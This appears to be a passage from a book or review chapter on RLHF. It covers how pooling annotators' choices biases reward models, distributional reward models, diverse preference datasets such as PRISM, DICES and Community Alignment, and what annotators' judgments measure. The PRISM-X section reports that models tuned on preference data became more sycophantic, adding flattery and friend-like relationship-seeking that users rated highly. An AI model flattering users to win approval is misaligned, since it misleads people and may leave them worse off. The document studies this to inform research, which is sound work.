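| Actionable | Plan | Sympathy | Explanation |

Two of the three annotators choose the explanation over the plan, two choose the plan over the sympathy, and two choose the sympathy over the explanation. Each annotator has a clear ranking, but their pooled choices form a cycle, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three replies the same score.

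Mixing pairs with opposite preferences may lead a reward model to learn spurious cues, such as the format of the text, as happened in early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). Writing down in advance what the preference in each pair was about helped the researchers avoid this.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking whether annotators understand the criteria differently by interviewing them or by using statistical methods from educational testing and survey research. One such method, differential item functioning, identifies questions that people from different groups answer differently even when they match on the quality the test is meant to measure. It requires several questions per criterion and a record of who answered them.

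A developer could also ask annotators which reply is most informative, most supportive and most actionable. If they agree on all three but still disagree about which is most helpful, they see the replies the same way and differ only over what counts as helpful. The developer could then give everyone the intended definition and ask again. Annotators who had misread the instruction should change their choices. Ghafouri and colleagues would fix this kind of misreading by improving the question.

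Some people would follow the new definition and still think that an assistant should be supportive above all. This is a real difference of view, and it may be appropriate to give different users different answers. In practice, such differences overlap with differences in how people read "helpful", since people who value support are probably more likely to read it as "supportive". *Judging with Confidence* (2025) cites psychological research that distinguishes people who define a problem differently from people who weigh the same considerations differently, but a single choice between two answers can't show which kind of difference led to it.

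### When the majority cares less

Pooling can go wrong even if every annotator reads the question correctly and has a stable preference. Suppose 70% of annotators favour answer A by 1 unit of utility, and 30% favour answer B by 3 units. If each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, members of the first group pick A with probability σ(1), or 73.1%, and members of the second pick it with probability σ(−3), or 4.7%. Overall, A wins

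0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 52.6%

of the time, so the reward model scores A higher by about 0.10. But average utility favours B, because 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2.

With β set to 0.1, a language model that started out equally likely to write either answer would write A about 74% of the time at the optimum. If the reward equaled average utility instead, the model would write B about 88% of the time.

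The reward model gets the order wrong because strengthening an already strong preference barely changes how often people choose the response they favour. People who favour B by 3 units already choose it 95% of the time. If they favoured it by 300 units, they would choose it practically every time, but A would still win 51.2% of comparisons because the majority mildly prefers it.

The example assumes that a unit means the same thing for everyone, which choices can't establish. Someone may pick B 95% of the time because the answer matters greatly to her, or because she reads carefully and rarely makes mistakes. If the minority's 3 units are worth 1 of the majority's, average utility favours A by 0.4 and the reward model ranks the two answers correctly. The claim that pooling harmed the minority in this example therefore depends on comparing strength of preference across people, which requires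 evidence other than their choices.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a general account of what pooling annotators' choices does. It defines "hidden context" as anything that affects those choices but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include an annotator's identity, her interpretation of "helpful", and the day of the week if it affects her mood.

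Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to American colleges. The company asks users whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so the reward model learns to score the information lower. That slightly improves the chatbot for the majority, but some poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

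Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a random annotator chooses it over an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score. With only two answers, the one that wins more than half the comparisons has the higher Borda count, as A does in the example above.

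With three or more answers, the ranking of any two can depend on the others. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that DPO follows the Borda count too, and that the result depends on which answers the developer includes in the comparisons. They imagine two equally large groups with these utilities:

| Group | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
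|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Answer 2 has the highest average, and it narrowly beats answer 1 when annotators compare the two directly. But answer 1 wins 57% of its comparisons with answer 3, while answer 2 wins only 52%, so comparisons with answer 3 help answer 1. The trained model favours answer 2 if answer 3 makes up 2% of the answers in the dataset, but favours answer 1 if that share is 4%, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Collecting more data in the same proportions wouldn't correct this.

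The Borda count can also favour an answer that nobody likes much. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, one third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries rank first, though they have the lowest average utility. But in this example users choose them over each alternative only 50.3% of the time, so the trained model would barely favour them.

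Pooling doesn't always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks answers by average utility if hidden context only adds random variation to people's utilities, independently and in the same way for every answer. This is the usual defence of pooling, and it may be roughly right for tired or distracted annotators. The defence fails for the Pell Grant, because that information matters a great deal to some users and very little to the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

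Average utility isn't obviously the right target either. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences, and that following the people with the strongest feelings could be dangerous. Annotators can also exaggerate their preferences to influence the result. For example, if the 70% who mildly favour A chose it every time, A would win 71.4% of comparisons instead of 52.6%.

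A little information about annotators would help developers who do want the average. Shirali and colleagues designed a variant of DPO that uses pairs of choices made by the same person. These pairs give some indication of how much people differ, so the training method can correct approximately for those differences. The developer only needs to know which choices came from the same person, not who that person is.

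### Reward models that predict a spread

An ordinary reward model's scores don't show that a pair is controversial. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and by 1.22 when they disagreed. When some annotators significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other, the gap was 1.34.

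They also tested whether a small gap between a reward model's scores for two answers could identify pairs with significant disagreement. On MultiPref, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on majority choices had an AUC of 0.458, and one trained on every annotator's choice had 0.438, both slightly worse than guessing. One likely reason is that people often disagree about answers that differ conspicuously, such as when one has 356 words and the other has 53. A reward model that has learned to score long answers higher will produce a large gap on these pairs, even though people disagree about them.

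Using a language model as the judge doesn't avoid the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that one such judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed and 73.1% of those where they agreed. They also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a model as judge. For 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to refuse, and the judge always preferred the answer that complied. A model deliberately trained to refuse such requests would lose points for doing so.

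Distributional reward models are an attempt to keep the disagreement. Instead of one score, they give each answer a range of scores. The simplest kind, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, predicts a mean m and a standard deviation s for each answer, and calculates the chance of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = Φ( (m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ, like σ in the Bradley-Terry model, turns any number into a probability. A second kind predicts a separate probability for each of several possible scores.

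Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both kinds of model on HH-RLHF, without giving the models information about whether annotators had judged a pair for helpfulness or harmlessness. In the first kind, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores after training on helpfulness data alone, 77% after training on harmlessness data alone, and 53% after training on both. The models had therefore detected the hidden criterion. The second kind showed the same drop but had lower figures of 63%, 53% and 41%, so these percentages are useful for comparing datasets but not as absolute measures of disagreement.

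The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of the prompts. When they used the second kind of distributional model and ranked each answer by the low end of its range, the rate fell to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Ranking by the low end penalises any answer that scores badly under one of the criteria, which suits jailbreaks but would give a small group of annotators something close to a veto if applied to every topic.

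Zhang and colleagues improved the first kind of model by training it on every annotator's judgment, including ties and the difference between slight and significant preferences. On MultiPref, it predicted individual choices as accurately as the Bradley-Terry model, at about 66%, and its AUC for finding pairs with significant disagreement rose to 0.615. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the distribution of scores from 1 to 5 reached an AUC of 0.648. Both AUCs are modest, since guessing would score 0.5.

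You also can't tell from the predicted spread why scores vary. Annotators may fall into groups with different preferences, they may read the criterion differently, or each annotator may be inconsistent. A mean and standard deviation don't properly represent even two opposing groups. Suppose everyone gives answer B a utility of 0, while 70% of annotators give A a utility of 1 and 30% give it −3. The mean for A is −0.2 and the standard deviation is about 1.8, which suggests mostly lukewarm, widely scattered opinions, although no one's utility for A is near −0.2.

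## Datasets with annotators from many backgrounds

A developer who suspects that annotators fall into groups with different preferences needs to know who made each choice. Anthropic published HH-RLHF without that information, and most other early datasets lack it too. Since 2023, several research teams have recruited more varied annotators and linked each judgment to the person who made it.

### How much background explains

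Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific. Each annotator filled in a survey about their background, values and how they thought an AI model should behave. They then held about six conversations on topics they chose. Two could be about anything, but two had to touch on their values and two on something people in their community disagree about.

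In each conversation, up to four of 21 models answered the annotator's opening message. The annotator rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100, and continued the conversation with the highest-rated model. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings. The researchers gave annotators no guidelines on what makes an answer good. They told the models to write no more than 50 words so that length would affect the ratings less.

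Background had some effect on what people talked about. Kirk and colleagues sorted 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics, then estimated how gender, age, birth region, ethnicity and religion changed a person's chance of raising each topic. About 11% of the estimates were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance. For example, women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region.

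But people from different groups also asked many of the same things. Among small clusters of very similar messages, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would have made them. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. Annotators who asked the same question also rated answers differently, so differences in topic don't explain all the differences in ratings.

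The researchers then ranked the models, using a subset of the data with equal numbers of the three types of conversation. The rankings varied with who took part and what they discussed. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, while Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial topics but not in those with no set topic, and Claude 2 did the reverse.

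Some of the regional changes may be noise. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of 100 annotators, the results varied too much to separate the top ten models clearly. PRISM has only 60 annotators from Asia and 118 from Africa, so a model could move several places in either region even if preferences there don't differ from those elsewhere.

The researchers also simulated what happens when a small panel chooses a model for everyone. They drew panels from the American annotators, picked the model each panel rated highest on average, and checked how well the wider group liked it. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that the wider group liked less. All-male panels did worse for the wider group than mixed panels of the same size.

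Panels of 100 white Americans seemed to do slightly better for the population as a whole than mixed panels of 100, but worse for non-white annotators. A developer who looked only at the average rating would have preferred the all-white panels.

No panel could have satisfied most people. An American annotator shown the most popular model's answer alongside those of three other models picked at random would choose the popular model's answer 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but she would still prefer one of the others more than half the time.

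### Why a handful of annotators isn't enough

PRISM's annotators wrote their own messages, so two people rarely judged the same answer. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) instead had many people judge the same conversations. In each conversation, someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe.

DICES has two parts. In the smaller one, 123 Americans each judged all 350 conversations on 16 safety questions, on topics such as harm, unfair bias and misinformation. In the larger one, 173 people in the United States and India judged 990 conversations. About 60 to 70 of them judged each conversation, compared with three to five people in most annotation projects.

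Suppose 40% of a population considers a conversation unsafe. A majority of five randomly chosen annotators will call it unsafe 32% of the time, so the recorded label depends heavily on which annotators were chosen. With 104 annotators, the majority would call it unsafe less than 2% of the time. The developer would also learn that roughly 40% of people consider it unsafe, which five votes are too few to establish.

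Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 people from the smaller pool for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104. They had aimed for equal numbers across age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. The final pool was fairly even by ethnicity, with 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial annotators, but nearly half were in the youngest age group.

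Which group agreed most depends on how the researchers measured agreement. On a measure of inter-rater reliability, Latine annotators agreed with each other significantly more than members of other groups did. Measured by the share of annotators who gave the most popular response, agreement was significantly higher among White annotators than in other groups, and significantly lower among multiracial annotators. The results may differ because reliability measures, such as kappa, usually correct for chance agreement, and a simple share does not.

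These comparisons rest on the judgments of only 104 people, who produced the 36,400 rows left after the exclusions. One unusually strict person makes up nearly 8% of the multiracial group, and collecting more conversations wouldn't reduce her influence, because she would judge those too.

DICES also records labels rather than comparisons, so a strict group and a lenient one might still rank the conversations in the same order. A developer would need comparisons from both groups to find out whether reward models trained on each group's comparisons would differ.

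### When the answers are too alike

Recruiting varied annotators does little good if the answers don't differ in ways they would disagree about. For example, if a user writes that she is struggling with a loss and all four of the model's replies are secular, the data can't show that a religious annotator wanted a reply that drew on faith.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) found that this happens often. They measured values on two scales derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

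The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as asking for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. Two answers represented opposite ends of a value scale, one was balanced, and one was the ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

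In every country, people's choices varied widely on both scales. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. In English, all 21 models leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Zhang and colleagues report that the models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

The researchers counted people as matched if they scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on both scales, and 41% did. The other 59% scored lower on at least one scale, but didn't necessarily dislike the models' answers. The main analysis also left out every case in which somebody chose the ordinary Llama answer, though those choices most directly showed that people were content with what a model normally writes.

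Some of the variation among people could also be chance. Only 70% of the requests concerned these two scales, so each person's score on a scale is an average of about seven choices. A person who picked at random among the other three answers would average 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The scores of many such people would centre on "balanced" and scatter in every direction, which is also how the researchers describe the real participants. The real spread may well be wider than random choices alone would produce.

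The evidence that models produce similar answers doesn't depend on these scores. Averaged across models, a set of four answers drawn from a model in the usual way contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. Making the choice of words more random didn't reliably raise these percentages, since a model can phrase the same secular advice in many ways.

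To fix this, the researchers asked a model to write all four answers together, rather than drawing them independently, so that they would "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose to 53%. Someone who held six conversations would now see, on average, between three and four opening sets containing a traditional answer, up from about one.

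To test whether this affects training, Zhang and colleagues took PRISM's opening messages and prepared three sets of answers: PRISM's original answers from 21 models, independent answers from one Llama model, and deliberately varied answers from the same model. GPT-4o simulated an annotator who always chose the answer closer to one value. The researchers tuned models on those choices and checked whether the models expressed that value more than before.

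Models fine-tuned using either kind of ordinary answers expressed the chosen value more than the original models did only about half the time, about the rate expected if they had learned nothing. Models fine-tuned using deliberately varied answers did so about 70% to 90% of the time. Asking one model for varied answers helped much more than adding 20 more models.

GPT-4o made all the choices in this experiment, so the results are not evidence of what people want. They do show that PRISM's answers were too similar for a model to learn these values from the choices, even when the simulated annotator chose on those values alone. Real annotators also respond to accuracy, tone and length, which would make their values even harder to detect.

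The researchers used the same technique to build Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For the opening message of each conversation, annotators chose among three deliberately varied answers and an ordinary one. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see where opinion is divided. The typical annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, which makes it easier to check whether someone favours the same kind of answer across many topics.

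Deliberately varying the values in the answers also has drawbacks. Showing annotators four answers with different values encourages them to think about values, even those who would otherwise have cared only about the travel tips, and this could produce more constructed preferences. A model's idea of a traditional answer may also be a caricature that many traditional people would reject. And adding a value the user didn't ask for can make an answer worse, as when a user asked for a formal outfit and was told to put sustainability first.

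### The same people two years later

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model trained on PRISM's ratings would still appeal, years later, to the people who gave them. If the ratings were mostly passing reactions, the model shouldn't appeal to them much. The study ran in September 2025 with 530 of the original annotators, from 52 countries. By then, 32% of them used a language model daily, compared with 5% in 2023.

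Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- **The generic model** was Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had already trained on its own preference data.
- **The pooled model** was the same Llama model after DPO training on all of PRISM's annotators together.
- **The personal model** also learned from everyone, but had a short numerical code for each annotator, learned from her own ratings, which the software placed before her messages.
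- **The prompted model** was an untuned Llama model, with either 8 or 70 billion parameters, that received a written description of the person.

Participants wrote an opening message, saw answers from four models and chose the best. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated them from 0 to 100. They did this for the three types of conversation in PRISM and a new type about emotional wellbeing.

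| Model | Chosen after first answers | Rating compared with generic model | Average length of first answer (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.8 | 355 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | 355 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | 306 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | 262 |

Both models trained on PRISM clearly beat the generic one. Based on the final rankings, the pooled model would beat it 58% of the time and the personal model 59%. The 2023 ratings therefore captured something these people still liked about 22 months later, even though PRISM's annotators had rated short answers from much older models.

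The personal codes added very little. The personal model would beat the pooled one only 51% of the time, which is consistent with no difference. Its average rating was about 1.5 points higher, a small but statistically significant gap. Participants also said they would pay 10 cents more for a hypothetical weekly subscription to the personal model.

Even that small gain may not come from personalization. The two models had somewhat different training objectives, so the personal model might be slightly better for everyone. The researchers could have tested this by giving some participants another person's code. If people liked the model as much with a stranger's code as with their own, the codes wouldn't be recording anything distinctive about them.

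So most of what lasted seems to be shared by PRISM's annotators. Kirk and colleagues had expected that training on people who want contradictory things might make the model worse for each of them, and were surprised to find that it didn't. They suggest that people's messages may reveal a lot about them. If religious people ask about prayer and others don't, a model trained on everyone's data can learn to answer each group differently without being told who is asking.

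Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests another explanation for the small gain from personal training. If PRISM's answers rarely differed in the values they expressed, an annotator's ratings couldn't teach the model much about her values. The gain would then be small because the data were limited, even if people differed a great deal.

### Value, style or both?

Some of what the models learned was plainly style. Their first answers averaged 49 characters longer than the generic model's, and each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. If length had caused that whole association, the additional 49 characters would have multiplied the odds by about 1.25. The actual odds were 1.31 times the generic model's for the pooled model and 1.46 times for the personal one.

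By this rough calculation, length could explain most of the pooled model's advantage on the first answer and more than half of the personal model's. It could also explain nearly all of the prompted model's disadvantage, since its shorter answers would multiply the odds by 0.82 and the actual figure was 0.80. In the researchers' own analysis, allowing for length also shrank the pooled model's advantage severely, but the personal model kept a significant lead over the generic one.

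PRISM limited answers to 50 words to keep length from influencing ratings. The limit narrowed the differences in length, but Kirk and colleagues found in the original study that longer answers still scored higher. Training can amplify a slight preference like this, and the tuned model is not held to 50 words.

The tuned models also became more sycophantic. GPT-5.4 graded the conversations on scales from 1 to 10, and the tuned models' scores rose by 0.50 points for excessive agreement or flattery, 0.63 for "relationship-seeking" (acting like a friend rather than a tool), and 0.46 for giving specific advice instead of generalities. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of each quality, even after the researchers controlled for length.

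Specificity had the strongest link with ratings, and it's hard to see that as a bias. Someone who asks how to cope with stress is usually better off with a concrete suggestion than a platitude. Sycophancy is more worrying because the person giving the rating may enjoy it and still be worse off. The experiment couldn't show long-term harm, since the average participant spent 52 minutes on it. A language model assigned the grades, and the links with ratings are correlations.

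There is much less evidence that the models learned people's values. If they had, their advantage should have been larger in conversations about values and controversies than in conversations where people could choose any topic. The personal model's results leaned that way, but no difference between the types of conversation was large enough to rule out chance. The models did about as well in conversations about emotional wellbeing, which PRISM hadn't covered. That suggests a general improvement in how they talked to people.

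The original PRISM analysis doesn't settle the question either. A few features of style, including length, lists and refusals, explained 6% of the variation in scores. People also use sliders differently, the models differed in quality, and annotators sometimes gave conflicting scores to answers to nearly identical prompts, so not all of the other 94% can be attributed to values. A reward model can't predict most of that remaining variation, which is why Movva and colleagues' short list of features could perform nearly as well as a reward model on PRISM even though style explains little of the variation in scores.

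PRISM's annotators also considered it less important for a model to reflect their values than to be factual, fluent and helpful. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave factuality, fluency and helpfulness average importance scores between 86 and 89. Reflecting their values averaged 54, and opinions varied widely. Many of them may want clear, specific answers from a chatbot more than answers that match their politics.

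### What people repeated

PRISM-X also asked participants directly whether their preferences had changed. In 2023 they had written a few sentences about how an AI model should behave. In 2025, 92% agreed that their old statement still represented them. When invited to edit it, 46.8% did, mostly in small ways.

This is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds, because the researchers showed people their old statements before asking whether they still agreed. It is easy to agree with a statement, especially one in favor of honesty and politeness. Wu's participants often defended answers they had rejected minutes earlier, so people may also endorse a statement because they believe they wrote it. In a stricter test, people would write a new statement and the researchers would compare it with the old one.

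The statements also differ from choices between answers. In the original study, the qualities that annotators called important in the survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring particular answers. An annotator could say in both 2023 and 2025 that honesty matters most, and still choose the more flattering answer each time.

Kirk and colleagues also report a self-consistency figure of 68.8%, which is how often the model a participant ranked first was also the one they rated highest. Chance would give 25%. Participants gave both judgments about the same conversations in the same sitting, so the figure measures the effect of changing the format. The study didn't test whether they would make the same choice two years later, because nobody judged an old pair of answers again.

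Participants' behavior matched their judgments much less. The model that a participant spoke to first or wrote to most was the one she preferred only about 30% to 39% of the time. This doesn't show that the ratings were wrong, since a participant may have spoken to a model first just because of its position on the screen or out of curiosity about an odd answer. But a developer who trained on engagement instead of ratings would reach different conclusions about what the same people prefer.

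### What a wider pool leaves out

All of PRISM's annotators had signed up to do online tasks for money. Kirk and colleagues matched their British and American samples to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, but this doesn't ensure that the people in each category are typical of it. A 70-year-old who takes paid surveys on Prolific may differ from most 70-year-olds in ways that affect how she judges a chatbot. The returning participants were also a self-selected third of the original group, and those who had disliked the first study may have been less likely to come back.

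Community Alignment used nationally representative samples for its survey of 15,000 people, but the annotators who produced its dataset came from a data labelling platform, which paid them $28 to $90 an hour. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education or region within each country.

The number of countries can also overstate a dataset's coverage. Americans and Britons make up 42% of PRISM's annotators, while people from Asia make up 4%. About 99% of PRISM's comparisons are in English, which excludes most people in many of the countries represented. Annotators working in a second language may also judge an answer's tone differently than they would in their first.

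Zhang and colleagues found that some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi than in English. An Indian annotator working in English would therefore see a different range of views than in Hindi, and her choices could change even if her values didn't. To fix this, the developer would have to generate the answers in Hindi as well as translate the instructions.

Even in a perfect sample, people in the same group would disagree. Aroyo and colleagues describe demographic categories as stand-ins for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of one and 50% of the other prefer the warm answer to the person panicking about a presentation. With thousands of annotators, the gap would be highly statistically significant. But a developer who guesses that everyone prefers the warm answer would be right 55% of the time,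 and knowing each person's group wouldn't make the guesses more accurate.

More detailed profiles helped only somewhat in PRISM-X. The paper gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, values, written preferences and actual conversations, then asked it to rank the four models as that participant would. GPT-4o identified the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time, which is better than the 25% expected from guessing but far below the 68.8% match between participants' own ratings and rankings. It still put the four models in nearly the right order on average, so a developer who checked only the averages would have thought the simulation worked.

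Participants rated how acceptable they found different ways of personalising a model. Methods based on what they had written or how they had rated answers averaged 74 out of 100, while methods that inferred their preferences from things like demographics, chat history or facial expressions averaged 53.

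## What learning human preferences can mean

Developers often describe RLHF as learning human preferences. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists the method's assumptions about people, starting with the assumptions that human preferences exist and that all of them can be measured. Lambert's book also starts from the first assumption. But a researcher who doubts both can still think RLHF is worth doing, because a model may learn something else from annotators' choices, such as a company's policy, a medical fact or the standards of a good assistant.

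### A preference measured with noise

Most technical work treats a choice as an imperfect sign of a preference that the annotator really has. Similarly, someone who steps on a cheap bathroom scale five times may get five different readings even though her weight hasn't changed. On this view, if an annotator changes her mind about a pair of answers, at least one of her choices was an error, and the developer needs more data or a better model of the errors.

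A common version adds a number for reliability to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = σ( k · (u_A − u_B) )

Here u is how much the annotator values each answer, and k is how reliably she picks the one she values more. When k is 0, she picks at random, and as k grows, she comes closer to always picking the answer she values more.

Researchers can also change the form of the preference model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* shows that Bradley-Terry is a special case of a broader family, so a developer whose data don't fit it can relax some of its assumptions. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a model that better predicted people's choices between short stretches of behaviour. In the usual model, people favour the stretch that earned more reward. In the new one, they favour the stretch that comes closer to the best possible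 decisions. Its better predictions suggest that some choices that had looked like errors were probably sensible judgments about something other than the reward earned. The study didn't involve chatbot answers.

A reward model may not need accurate probabilities. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that it only has to put answers in the right order. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a model that predicts annotators' choices well enough will probably also order answers as the "true reward" would. The proof assumes that a true reward exists, so it isn't evidence that one does.

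The data also can't show that annotators are trying to pick the better answer. Reversing the signs of k and every u leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged, but the formula then describes annotators who reliably pick the answer they value less. Annotators did this in part of HH-RLHF, where they were instructed to pick the more harmful reply.

Pooling pairwise choices from different people can also hide how their preferences differ. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that developers can't identify the types of annotator in a dataset from pairwise choices alone, and need rankings of at least three answers. Suppose half of the annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would if everyone ranked the answers at random. Full rankings distinguish the two cases, because B never comes first in the divided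 group but comes first a third of the time in the random one. OpenAI did collect rankings for InstructGPT, but the Bradley-Terry model compares only two answers at a time, so it can't use this difference.

Defenders of this reading can point out that people who had no part in the training data also prefer the output of models trained with RLHF. In OpenAI's study, a separate group of annotators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training annotators did, which could not have happened if the training data were random clicks. A developer whose product strangers like better may reasonably set aside the question of whether preferences exist.

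This is good evidence that the choices reflect something people have in common, but that may be a shared weakness. If most people mistake a confident tone for accuracy, a model that learns to sound confident will appeal to other people for the same reason it appealed to the annotators. OpenAI's separate group also consisted of paid contractors following the company's instructions, which makes them less like ordinary users.

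A developer could test the noisy-measurement reading by letting people use the answers before judging them. Someone who asked for a train route could choose between two answers, make the journey, and choose again. If people who weren't involved in training the model still prefer its answers after learning which were right, that reading looks much stronger.

### A preference made by the question

The bathroom scale comparison relies on the person having a weight before she steps on the scale. Suppose a grieving user asks a chatbot what her late father would have thought of her new job. In one answer, the chatbot says he would have been proud. In the other, it says it can't know but asks what he was like. Few annotators, though, will have had a view on which answer is better before they saw the pair.

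An annotator can still choose for good reasons. She might think of comfort, which favours the first answer, or of honesty, which favours the second. Ghafouri and colleagues describe research on political opinion in which people hold many considerations at once and answer from whichever come to mind. If she thinks of comfort first 70% of the time, she picks the first answer 70% of the time, and its Bradley-Terry score is 0.85 higher than the second's.

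Now suppose the instructions open by mentioning truthfulness, and the annotator thinks of comfort first only 40% of the time. The first answer then scores 0.41 lower than the second. The developer could collect a million choices under each set of instructions and get two very precise score differences with opposite signs. Neither is a biased estimate of the other, and if the annotator had no view beforehand, there is no third value that both estimate.

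Someone who treats feedback as a noisy measurement of preferences could reply that the annotator's way of weighing comfort against honesty is a stable fact about her, and that the developer should model the effect of the wording. That may be right for many people. The dispute then depends on whether the two groups' choices converge after half an hour of reflection. If they do, the annotators had some underlying view that the wording was obscuring. If the gap remains, the developer's choice of wording partly decided which answer the model learned to give.

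The idea that people construct preferences when asked fits the existing evidence from repeated and reworded questions better when the questions are contested than when they are clear. Annotators who choose between a correct train time and a wrong one, for example, are not inventing a preference on the spot. A view that an annotator forms while thinking about a question can be better than one she has held for years, but a developer can't report it as something she wanted all along.

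*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* cites an argument from some economists that preferences may be a convenient way of summarising habits, duties, social norms and legal limits, rather than a record of what people value. It also mentions people's preferences about their own preferences. For example, a user might always choose the flattering answer but wish she didn't prefer it. A better noise model would only confirm her preference for flattery, because her choices are consistent.

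### Three jobs for an annotator

Coyne distinguishes three roles annotators can have: extending the designers' judgment, giving evidence, and exercising authority. Evidence can be about a fact or about a community's views, and each needs a different method.

Suppose a user wants to lose weight before a wedding and asks how to go five days without food. The model gives her a day-by-day plan and tells her to stop if she feels faint. The developer asks 100 annotators whether the answer is harmful, and 60 say that it is. Coyne's account implies a different procedure for each job:

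| What annotators do | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check their answers | What the 60–40 split means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers do | Does this answer break our policy on harm? | Compare them with the designers' own labels | One side misjudged what the designers want |
| Give evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise, such as doctors | Given what you know, is this plan dangerous? | See whether annotators agree | The plan is probably dangerous, if the annotators know the subject |
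| Give evidence about a community | A representative sample | Would people in your community find this harmful? | Don't use agreement or the designers' labels | The community is divided, and the developer should keep the 60% figure |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative group | Should the assistant be allowed to give this answer? | Don't use agreement or the designers' labels | The answer loses the vote, if majority rule is fair here |

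If annotators are extending the designers' judgment, the designers can overrule all 100 of them, because the annotators are only saving time by guessing what the designers would choose. InstructGPT's researchers described their project similarly when they said they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

The designers can't dismiss the result so easily if the annotators are giving evidence about a fact. If 101 people judge the fasting plan and each independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if the danger isn't obvious without medical training and each person has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2% of the time, and five doctors could easily give better evidence than 100 people recruited online.

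When annotators have authority, their judgments give the designers a reason to act whether or not the designers agree with them. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature. The annotators needn't know more about fasting than anyone else, but they have to be chosen by a fair procedure, and the company has to agree to be bound by their decisions. He doesn't think majority rule is always the fair way to combine their votes, especially if the same minority keeps losing.

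Coyne thinks that the jobs of evidence and authority can often be combined. A jury's verdict, for example, carries weight both because juries tend to find the truth and because the court picked the jurors at random. But authority and extension can't be combined. If a company recruits a representative panel and then removes the members who disagree with its staff, the panel represents only the staff. Coyne warns that if the company still advertises the panel as independent, it may appear to pass on responsibility for decisions it made itself.

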